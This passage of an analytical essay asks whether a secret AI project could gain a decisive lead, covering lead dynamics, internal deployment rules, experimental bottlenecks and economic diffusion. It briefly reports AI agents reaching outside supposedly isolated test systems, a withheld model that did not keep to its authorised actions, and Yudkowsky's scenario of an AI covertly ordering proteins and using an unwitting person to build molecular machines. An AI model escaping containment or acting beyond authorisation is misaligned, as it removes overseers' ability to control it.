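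AI development has so far looked more like Hanson's picture. The leading developers use similar neural networks, train them on text written by outsiders, and buy chips that other companies design and manufacture. But Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens once AI does the research, and Anthropic reports that it already leaves 26% of its research and development largely to AI. By Yudkowsky's arithmetic, making that part 50% better would improve the whole by 13%, which falls between his two examples. If the share keeps rising, Engelbart's failure will become a weaker guide to whether one project could stay far ahead.

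### What acceleration does to a lead

A lead of a given number of months is more valuable when progress is faster. Chan and colleagues calculate that at ten times the present pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks.

Suppose a rival is three months behind a leader. The leader automates its research and begins to progress ten times as fast, and the rival does the same three months later. The table shows each project's progress in months at the old pace, counted from where the leader was when it sped up.

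| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's position | Rival's position | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | −1 | 21 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The rival is three months behind throughout, but by the third month the gap is worth 30 months of progress at the old pace. The gap then stops growing because both projects are improving at the same speed. If the leader reaches a limit after six months, the rival catches up three months later. The leader has to turn its lead into lasting power before then if it wants to keep it.

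If the leader instead sells the system that automated its research, and this lets the rival speed up at the same time as the leader, the gap stays at three months of old-pace progress, which the rival could cover in about nine days at the new pace. An accelerating leader therefore has a strong reason to keep its best system to itself, but it would give up the revenue from selling it.

### How rivals catch up

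Knowledge can spread even if the leader sells nothing. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, describes how published research and the movement of staff and interns carry ideas between companies. Talented researchers often prefer employers who let them publish, because publications build their reputations. If every developer had the same algorithms and source code, they would differ mainly in compute and data, and more of them could build systems close to the best.

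Copying takes time, however. According to Grace's readers, Bostrom suggested in his book that even a rival that closely monitored the leader might need months to change its approach. One reader asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another answered that the code might not suit the rival's computers, and that the rival might first need to be convinced that its own method would lose.

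Theft could be quicker, because a trained model is a set of files, and a thief who copies them can have the leader's system without repeating the research. The thief still needs enough chips to run many copies, and the stolen model starts to go out of date when the leader builds the next one, which might take only weeks in a fast takeoff.

Measured leads between released models are short. Epoch AI puts the median time a model holds the lead at about seven weeks. Chan and colleagues also cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If progress were ten times faster, a seven-week lead would equal about 16 months of progress at today's pace, and a four-month lead would equal more than three years.

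More recent rankings have also changed quickly. On 7 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI shared first place with 53 points, according to *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (Artificial Analysis, September 2026). By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. A company can overtake its own model, as Anthropic did here, so the time a model spends in first place is an imperfect measure of its developer's lead. These rankings also leave out unreleased systems, which matter most to the bunker picture.

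### Secret models and withheld models

A developer can keep a powerful model out of public hands by concealing that it exists, or by announcing it and refusing to let most people use it. Only concealment prevents rivals and governments from knowing that they need to respond.

Developers usually use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. That is almost as long as the median model holds the public lead. A rival whose public models matched Anthropic's during those weeks could therefore have been behind, unless it had an unannounced model of its own.

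The public knew about GPT-6 Astra before most people could use it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "critical" level of cyber capability, as Reuters (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. The company began giving selected organisations access on 3 September, almost four weeks after outsiders learned that a potentially dangerous system existed.

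Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, came closer to release before OpenAI held it back. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI dropped plans for an October public release because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. By 28 September, the press had reported both the model's name and the reason OpenAI withheld it. OpenAI has also published mathematics from another unreleased model.

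None of these cases comes close to the two years that the Omegas kept Prometheus secret. They also all became public, so they can't show how often a developer keeps a model secret for longer.

### What developers have to report

Internal deployment means using an AI system only inside the organisation that developed it. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines the term in much the same way. Many AI rules apply when a company offers a product to others, so it is less clear what they require before then. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, two American state laws and a proposed federal law.

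The state laws are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. The states don't receive the underlying test results and have no independent way to check the summaries. Developers have to publish transparency reports only when they make a model available to someone else. Both laws also require a review before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. New York requires developers to register, but the register doesn't list their internal models.

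The European rules appear to cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use. They exempt systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think this exemption should not cover AI that speeds up commercial model development. Nobody has yet tested these boundaries. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators would mainly receive a general description of its safety procedures, because the detailed reports are due when a model goes on the market.

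The federal proposal would let officials demand code, training data and the model itself, but they would need to know which company to ask. The proposal's ban on deploying a model that breaks the rules would apply only once the model left the developer's control. Kwon and Casper think a company could run a very capable internal system for years without detection, unless an employee reported it.

A company could therefore obey the California law and tell the public nothing about its best model until release. It would still have to tell the state something about the risks, but the state might learn too late. If AI progress were ten times faster than it is now, the three months between summaries would contain as much progress as two and a half years do today. Companies also decide which changes to a model are large enough to disclose, so a long series of small improvements might not prompt an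 earlier report.

### What a hidden project would need

Data centres are harder to conceal than models. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, September 2026) lists Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts. That is roughly the average electricity use of three-quarters of a million American homes. A secret site of that size would need a large power supply and an enormous number of chips, so utilities, suppliers and construction workers would all know something about it.

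These people might not know what the site was for, just as the Omegas' builders didn't. A real AI company wouldn't have to lie, because it could run its secret model in a well-known data centre alongside the models it sells. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its AI research without outsiders being able to see it.

A project could also be small enough to avoid attention. According to Grace, Bostrom thought that governments could easily monitor very large projects but might struggle to trace small ones designed to be secret from the start. In his paper on openness, Bostrom describes a case in which everyone shares most of the necessary ideas and enough computing power is already available, so a small team might succeed by adding one final insight. But if frontier AI continues to need hundreds of megawatts, such a team would have to rent or steal most of its compute.

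The project would also have to stay secret, and staff may leave or talk to reporters. The AI itself may also break out. In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated.

Raising money is another difficulty for a secret project. *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (Reuters, September 2026) indicates how much a leading developer now tries to raise at once. Investors want evidence that their money is producing something. Customers provide that evidence as well as revenue, so a company with no product has to persuade investors to wait.

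Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has tried to build such a company. He left in 2024 and helped found Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Its existence and goal were public from the start, so only its research was secret. Sutskever said it had raised $3 billion by late 2025, a tenth of what OpenAI was seeking in a single round the following year.

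Sutskever had also become less committed to the original plan. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the company might release something earlier if superintelligence took a long time, and that it was valuable for people to see powerful AI at work in the world. Even if the company went straight to superintelligence, he expected it to release the system gradually.

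Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Sutskever told OpenAI researchers in 2023 that the company would build a bunker before it released artificial general intelligence, a common term for roughly human-level AI. He thought governments would want the technology so badly that the scientists who built it would need the bunker for protection, and he added that going inside would be optional. The remark does not support the idea of keeping the machine sealed away, because he was talking about protecting people before a release.

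### A state project

A government has the best chance of running an isolated project. It can pay for data centres without revenue from customers, classify what happens inside them and punish employees who talk. It could also take over a company that was already ahead, which would be easier than starting from nothing. But engineers would disappear from public work and the company's products might stop improving, which foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice.

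The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the obvious precedent. It employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most of the public knew nothing about it until the United States bombed Hiroshima in 1945. But Soviet spies sent its secrets to Moscow during the war, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test.

The bomb may or may not have given the United States a decisive strategic advantage in those four years. One of Grace's readers thought the United States might have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities before the Soviet Union could respond. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that early American bombers might not have got through its defences. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world,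 a small group inside the project could hardly have done so.

A state AI project might fare better, because four years would be a very long lead during a fast takeoff. Discovery would also be more dangerous, because a rival that learned of the project and believed it was about to lose permanently might attack first, a risk that Chan and colleagues raise. Hiding the project from the public would then do the government little good unless it could also hide it from other states.

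## Whether a sealed system could develop new technology

A hidden project also has to invent something, as Tegmark's Prometheus did without a laboratory. How plausible this is depends on the field. A computer can check a proof by itself, but testing whether a new compound damages the liver requires making it and giving it to an animal or a person.

### The feedback each field needs

Researchers in every field propose ideas and find out which ones work. The table shows roughly how long one round takes and how much of it could happen on computers alone.

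| Field | How researchers find out whether an idea works | Time for one round | What a sealed computer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Check every step of the proof | Seconds to days by computer, months or years by human experts | All of it |
| Software | Run the program and test it | Seconds to weeks | Nearly all of it |
| Chip design | Simulate the circuit, then manufacture a sample | Hours or days to simulate, months to manufacture | The simulation |
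| Materials | Make a sample and measure it | Days or weeks, and years to show that it lasts | Simulation only |
| Drugs | Test on cells, then animals, then people | Days or weeks, then months, then often years | Simulation only |
| Atom-scale manufacturing | Build a device and see whether it works | Unknown, because the tools don't exist | Simulation only |

The times for drugs come from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei on what advanced AI could achieve. Amodei runs Anthropic and used to work in biology.

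A sealed machine would do best in mathematics and software, where it could test and correct ideas many times a day, though large software experiments would still use up scarce compute. It could also make substantial progress on processor layout, since chip designers already simulate circuits before manufacturing them. A new method of manufacturing chips is harder to develop because it depends on how light, gases and silicon behave in real equipment.

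Simulations can generate huge numbers of candidate materials, but researchers can misidentify even a real sample. In 2023 a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. The chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave and their colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. They blamed poor automated analysis of the X-ray measurements, and predictions that did not account for how atoms can swap places in a crystal.

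### A programme that is four-fifths thinking

Suppose a development programme takes ten years. The researchers spend two of those years waiting for experiments to finish and eight thinking, which includes reading, designing and analysing results. If AI does the thinking 100 times as fast, the eight years shrink to about a month, but the two years of waiting remain. The programme can therefore never become more than five times as fast, however fast the thinking gets. Thorstad applied the same arithmetic to AI research.

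The limit changes if better thinking also removes some of the experiments. The table shows how long the programme takes in each case.

| Speed of thinking | All experiments still needed | Half still needed | A tenth still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 2.8 years | 1.8 years | 1 year |
| 100 times faster | 2.1 years | 1.1 years | 0.3 years |
| Instant | 2 years | 1 year | 0.2 years |

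Once thinking is 100 times as fast, speeding it up further saves less than a month, while halving the number of experiments saves a year. A government could build laboratories inside the fence, but this would only shorten delivery times, because cells would not grow any faster there.

It also matters whether the experiments depend on each other. Two years of waiting might consist of 24 month-long experiments. A large enough laboratory can run them all in the same month if they are independent, but they will take the full two years if each one depends on the result of the last.

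AI might reduce the number of experiments needed by finding answers in existing data, replacing some tests with simulations, or choosing experiments that rule out more possibilities at once. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that if laboratory time became the main constraint, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on planning the most useful experiments. They also cite AlphaFold, which researchers have used to predict more than 200 million protein structures.

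### Amodei's five limits

Amodei considers AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs in millions of copies. He lists five things that would still limit it:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at a fixed pace, and researchers often have to finish one experiment before they can plan the next.
- **Lack of data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
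- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
- **Human constraints.** These include laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and a computation requires a minimum amount of energy.

He expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time. It might develop a test on cells that replaces one on live animals, or help build a larger particle accelerator sooner.

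Amodei guesses that AI could increase the rate of the most important discoveries in biology at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He thinks that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in the field, and that most of these are new tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A few researchers make them, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than laboratory time. Biologists could also have made many of them sooner. They had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general.

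A tenfold speed-up is twice the limit in the example above, but the two are compatible because AI could run many programmes at once as well as remove experiments. Ten programmes run in parallel produce ten times as many discoveries, even if none of them finishes sooner. Amodei thinks many of the major discoveries don't depend on each other, so he can expect a large gain from parallel programmes. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because too many animal experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time.

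Better thinking could shorten clinical trials. Amodei says trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. A drug with a large effect needs less evidence. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. Trials of treatments for ageing are harder to speed up because ageing takes decades. Researchers would first need an early sign in the body that reliably showed whether a treatment was working.

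The AI Amodei describes orders materials, controls laboratory robots and tells people which experiments to run. His estimate is therefore for an AI that can use the world's biology laboratories, and one sealed in a bunker would presumably do worse.

### Molecular machines with few experiments

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could do without most experiments. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he wrote that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he described how an AI might get from a computer to working molecular machines:

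1. It designs proteins that will assemble themselves into a tiny factory. Living cells already contain machines that build proteins from genetic instructions, so such things are physically possible.
2. It emails the DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order.
3. It pays or persuades someone, who doesn't know an AI is involved, to mix the proteins.
4. The resulting factory builds more capable machines.

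He offered this as a minimum for what a superintelligence could do, on the grounds that a cleverer mind would find something better.

The webcam example has a weakness that also affects the larger argument. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict almost exactly the same fall, so no webcam could measure the difference. Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be one of the hypotheses. The reasoner would need better measurements to choose it over Newton's theory, much as particle physicists now need them to choose between their own theories.

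Chemists have long disputed whether machines that build things atom by atom could work. Between 2001 and 2003 Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize winner in chemistry, argued about this with Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea. Smalley said such a machine would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms near a reaction, but that there was no room for them and atoms would stick to them. Enzymes work without fingers, but he argued that they need water and can't make materials such as steel. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that his machines would instead hold reactive molecules in position and press them together. Nobody has built such a machine, so the dispute remains open.

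A sealed system would also have difficulty predicting how new technology would behave. Physicists know the equations that govern molecules, but the computation needed to solve them exactly grows exponentially with the number of interacting electrons. Chemists therefore use approximations and check them by experiment. AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures without solving these equations because it learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over decades, but no similar archive exists for machines that nobody has built.

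Small chances of error also compound. If a machine has 100 new parts and each has a 95% chance of working as designed, the chance that all of them work is about 0.6%. At 99.9% per part, it is about 90%. An AI that could only reach 95% per part could order 1,000 different designs at once and have a 99.7% chance that at least one worked, provided that the designs failed for unrelated reasons. But if all the designs relied on the same wrong approximation, they might all fail, and the AI would have to learn from the failures and order again.

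The physicist Michael Nielsen takes a position between Yudkowsky and his critics in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). He notes that scientists can't simply deduce their results from first principles, because science depends on many facts that someone has to observe, sometimes over a long time. He still expects superintelligence to speed up science greatly. Robots could collect data faster than people. New bottlenecks would appear, but later systems might remove those too.

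Even if Yudkowsky is right about the chemistry, his AI needs the internet, a company that fills its orders and a person with a beaker. His scenario describes an AI that reaches the outside world with very little help, so it is no reason to think that an AI with no outside contact could build anything.

### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse go beyond biology. They predict a "technology explosion", in which AI produces as much technological progress in ten years or less as the recent rate would produce in a century. They expect this period to begin soon after AI research effort matches that of all human researchers.

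MacAskill and Moorhouse's Forethought paper uses the same kind of equation as the models of AI research, with λ = 0.75 for duplicated work and β = 2.4 for ideas getting harder to find. For technology to advance ten times as fast, research effort must first rise about 21-fold. It must then grow by 40% a year to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, which is another 29-fold over the decade, or about 620-fold in total. They expect AI research effort to grow 10-million-fold in that time, even if developers could no longer enlarge their training runs.

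This first calculation treats all research as thinking. To account for laboratory work, they weight thinking at 0.7 and physical work and equipment at 0.3, based on labour's share of research spending. If the physical part doesn't grow, thinking has to increase about 10,000-fold instead of 620-fold. That is still only a thousandth of the increase they expect.

The formula makes this possible by assuming that enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment, which isn't true of the ten-year programme above. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge the problem in a footnote and try a version in which extra researchers eventually do little but wait for experiments. In that version, a 10-million-fold increase raises growth in technology only slightly above the tenfold mark, and they concede that the case is no longer clear if ideas also become harder to find.

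They reply that progress in some fields can make up for delays in others. Even with no progress at all in medicine or particle physics, large enough advances in mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could add up to a century's worth of progress overall. This is a reasonable defence of the claim about average progress, but the Omegas would need progress in the particular fields behind their products, which included batteries, solar panels and superconducting wire that someone has to make and test.

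MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that a century's worth of technological progress will happen in a single decade. Chan and colleagues are less confident. They think that even AI far better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, because running experiments, setting up supplies of specialised materials and complying with regulations all take time.

### Factories that build factories

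The physical limits would loosen if machines could build more machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an "industrial explosion". AI and robots would replace human labour in mines, factories and power plants, then use the output to build more machines, so growth would no longer depend on the number of workers.

They estimate the pace from current costs. A humanoid robot costs about $100,000 and could work five times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week. If that person earns $50,000 a year, the robot does $250,000 worth of work a year. After $25,000 a year for electricity and upkeep, it pays for itself in just over five months. Factories take longer. If an automated factory can build another in two years, and three-quarters of these factories are doing so, their number doubles about every two and a half years.

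Forethought concludes from such figures that industrial output could double every few years or even months. MacAskill and Moorhouse think peak growth might be even faster, because a population of fruit flies can double its total weight in under a week in ideal conditions. The robot calculation assumes that robots can do everything the worker did, but MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that today's general-purpose robots have the dexterity of someone extremely drunk. It also keeps the price of labour constant, although millions of robots would drive it down.

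People would have to build the first capable robots, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an industrial explosion to start fairly gradually. It would be impossible to hide in a bunker, since it would need land, mines and power plants on an enormous scale. A secret project could design the robots, but it would have to operate openly to benefit from them.

### Mathematics from an unreleased model

Mathematics is the best place to look for invention without a laboratory, and AI produced a lot of new mathematics in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had each been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reported that Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier steps, had verified all ten proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*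 credits the model with the arguments and says staff helped write the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean.

Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, though this doesn't make the proofs wrong. The borrowing suggests that the model benefited from other people's latest work, an advantage that a machine with a fixed copy of the web would gradually lose.

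On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. A newer, unreleased model had largely written the manuscripts. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. An average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a commercial OpenAI product.

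OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company revised 14 others. By late November, Lean proofs covered about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

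People check such work slowly. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to number theory, his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A mathematician writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

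These delays would matter less to a sealed machine. It would need only a correct proof, not a readable paper, and could move on to the next theorem as soon as a checker such as Lean verified the proof. Someone would still have to check that the statement Lean verified is the one they meant to prove. Even so, the verified results are good evidence that AI can make new discoveries in mathematics without waiting for experiments. OpenAI has also published a result about distances between points, found by a general-purpose model without special training in mathematics. Outside mathematicians have checked the result.

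The company's most famous claim is harder to interpret. In September it announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took 88 hours to find the proof, and that formalising and checking it took another 17. But two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company began the effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two similarly famous problems. If the allegation is true, the model had outside help.

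A proof is also not yet a technology. An engineer who wants a quieter pump still has to build one and listen to it.

### Results that depend on a laboratory

The evidence on laboratory work is much thinner. A sealed system would depend on people to carry out its instructions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 153 novices to do physical laboratory tasks with either AI models or only the internet. About 5% of the AI group (roughly four people) and 7% of the internet group (roughly five) completed the core sequence of tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. For example, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, but the difference could be due to chance.

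The trial used models from mid-2025, which are well behind those of late 2026, so it doesn't show what current systems could teach a beginner. It is also weak evidence about experienced staff, such as the engineers the Omegas hired, who already have the manual skills the novices lacked.

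## How AI capability spreads through the economy

A new technology can take decades to change how most people work, even after engineers have built and tested it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use across firms, households and governments. If AI diffuses much more slowly than it improves, the world could be little changed when superintelligence arrives, as the bunker picture claims, even if nobody keeps anything secret.

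The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a well-known case for slow diffusion in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They call AI "normal" because they think people should treat it as a powerful tool they can control, not as something like a new species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the job market of 2035, but that AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

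Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they called it strange that interest in their essay surged after many people found GPT-5, OpenAI's main release of 2025, disappointing.

### Four stages

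Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to economic effect into four stages, each with its own speed limits. The table is based on a talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that Narayanan gave at a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Standard tests | Researchers crowd into the same approaches |
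| Applications | A code editor with built-in AI | Studies of how much the product helps its users | Products are unreliable, and the last details take long to get right |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and some uses are unsafe |
| Diffusion | Products tailored closely to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and social norms have to change |

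Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. A language model can pass the bar exam, but Narayanan points out that lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. A law firm might use AI to search and summarise documents but still leave the legal arguments to people. If the firm bills by the hour, it would also have to change how it charges before it could profit from working faster. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many motions, they may do so, leaving neither client better off. Narayanan and Kapoor think such arms races use up much of AI's benefit in law and in scientific research.

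### Tasks where mistakes are costly

AI spreads most slowly where a mistake can kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor have studied hospital trials of AI that predicts conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Prospect, these systems often fail in real use.

A tool can seem accurate in testing and still be of little help on a ward. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis, and the tool flags 90% of them but also 10% of the other patients. It raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. Nurses who find that about five in six alarms are false may start to ignore them all.

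Self-driving cars took decades partly because drivers meet many unusual situations. A company has to put cars on the road to discover those situations, but it can't safely let the cars drive alone until they can handle them. Fatal crashes are also rare, so showing that self-driving cars cause fewer of them than human drivers do takes an enormous amount of driving. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. If so, slow adoption also slows AI's improvement, though less in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers.

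High adoption figures in a risky profession can be misleading. The American Medical Association found that most doctors were using AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Doctors who want to hand over more of their judgement face malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation.

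### Electric motors and rebuilt factories

Narayanan and Kapoor use the electrification of factories as a historical model. Thomas Edison opened his first generating stations in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half.

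In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long metal shafts that ran through the building, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Owners placed machines where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors, and a single fault could stop a whole section. The first factories to use electricity often just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little.

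The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, spread them over one floor, and repair one without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new building, and few owners wanted to abandon an old one that still worked. Engineers and managers also had to learn how to design and run such factories.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), puts the delay between the first adoption of electricity and productivity gains across American manufacturing at two to four decades. IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies* uses the longer figure and describes dynamos as "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station.

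The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good model for AI, because it helped economists predict the delayed payoff from computers, but he gives equal weight to two other episodes. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without any radical new technology, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early. Like electricity, AI could pay off only after a long delay, but its boom could be shorter.

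### Why productivity can fall first

A new technology can lower measured productivity for a while. Suppose a company has 100 employees who produce $10 million worth of goods a year, or $100,000 each. It moves ten of them to a year-long project to reorganise the company around AI. The other 90 produce $9 million, so output per employee falls by 10%. The ten employees have created a better way of working, but economic statistics mostly don't count it as output.

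If the company can then produce $12 million with all 100 employees, measured productivity rises by a third from its low point, although the company is only 20% more productive than when it began. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve because its graph dips before it climbs.

Learning to use AI can also slow people down. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did more and better work on tasks the model could handle but substantially worse work on tasks it couldn't. They also cite a 2025 randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about programmers now. But the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask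 people how much time AI saves them.

The J-curve makes the productivity figures hard to interpret. Researchers found almost no effect of AI on the Danish labour market up to early 2024. This could mean that AI was not very useful at work, or that firms were still investing in adopting it. The result is consistent with both the fast and slow views of diffusion.

### Adoption in 2026

The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI in any part of their business. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that 22% said they did in July 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts the same as a bank that uses AI in every department.

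*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* breaks down the bureau's figures for November 2025 to January 2026. In that period, 18% of firms used AI, but the share rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because the firms that used AI were larger than average. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50–60% used it. But 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The firms surveyed expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, and it roughly did.

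AI adoption has grown far more slowly than METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time. At half a percentage point a month, adoption would not reach 50% of firms until early 2031. If the time horizon kept doubling every 131 days, it would grow about 8,000-fold over the same period. Neither trend has to continue, and new technologies often spread faster once they become familiar.

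A firm can also use AI without profiting from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents (extending the use of AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks beyond a trial), up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on profit before interest and tax stayed at 37%. That figure counts even tiny effects, so it doesn't show how much those firms gained. The J-curve predicts that agents would spread without more firms reporting an effect on profit, but the same would happen if many of the agents were not worth their cost.

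The clearest evidence of lost gains comes from software, where AI is strongest. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. Coding activity reflects the work that leads up to a release, which is a version of a program that programmers make available to users. Downloads, which show whether users wanted the extra software, did not rise to match.

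The arithmetic that limits a partly automated research programme can also explain the difference between the first two figures. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, with 36 spent writing code and 64 spent deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the 36 hours shrink to about 13, but the other 64 don't change. The release now takes about 77 hours, so the team can produce about 30% more releases in the same time. These hours are invented to fit the study's result, which may have another explanation.

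### Did chatbots break the pattern?

People who expect fast diffusion usually begin with ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that it reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that nearly 53% of the population adopted generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, within three years of its mass-market introduction. The personal computer and the internet both took longer. In the United States, the share of people who say they use it at work or privately reached 62% in May 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

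Narayanan and Kapoor consider it misleading to compare ChatGPT's early growth with that of Instagram and Netflix. A social network is of little use until a user's friends join, and Netflix launched with a limited selection and required a subscription. User numbers after two months also show only how many people were curious. ChatGPT apparently took about another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million, and offices take longer to change how they work than people take to open an account.

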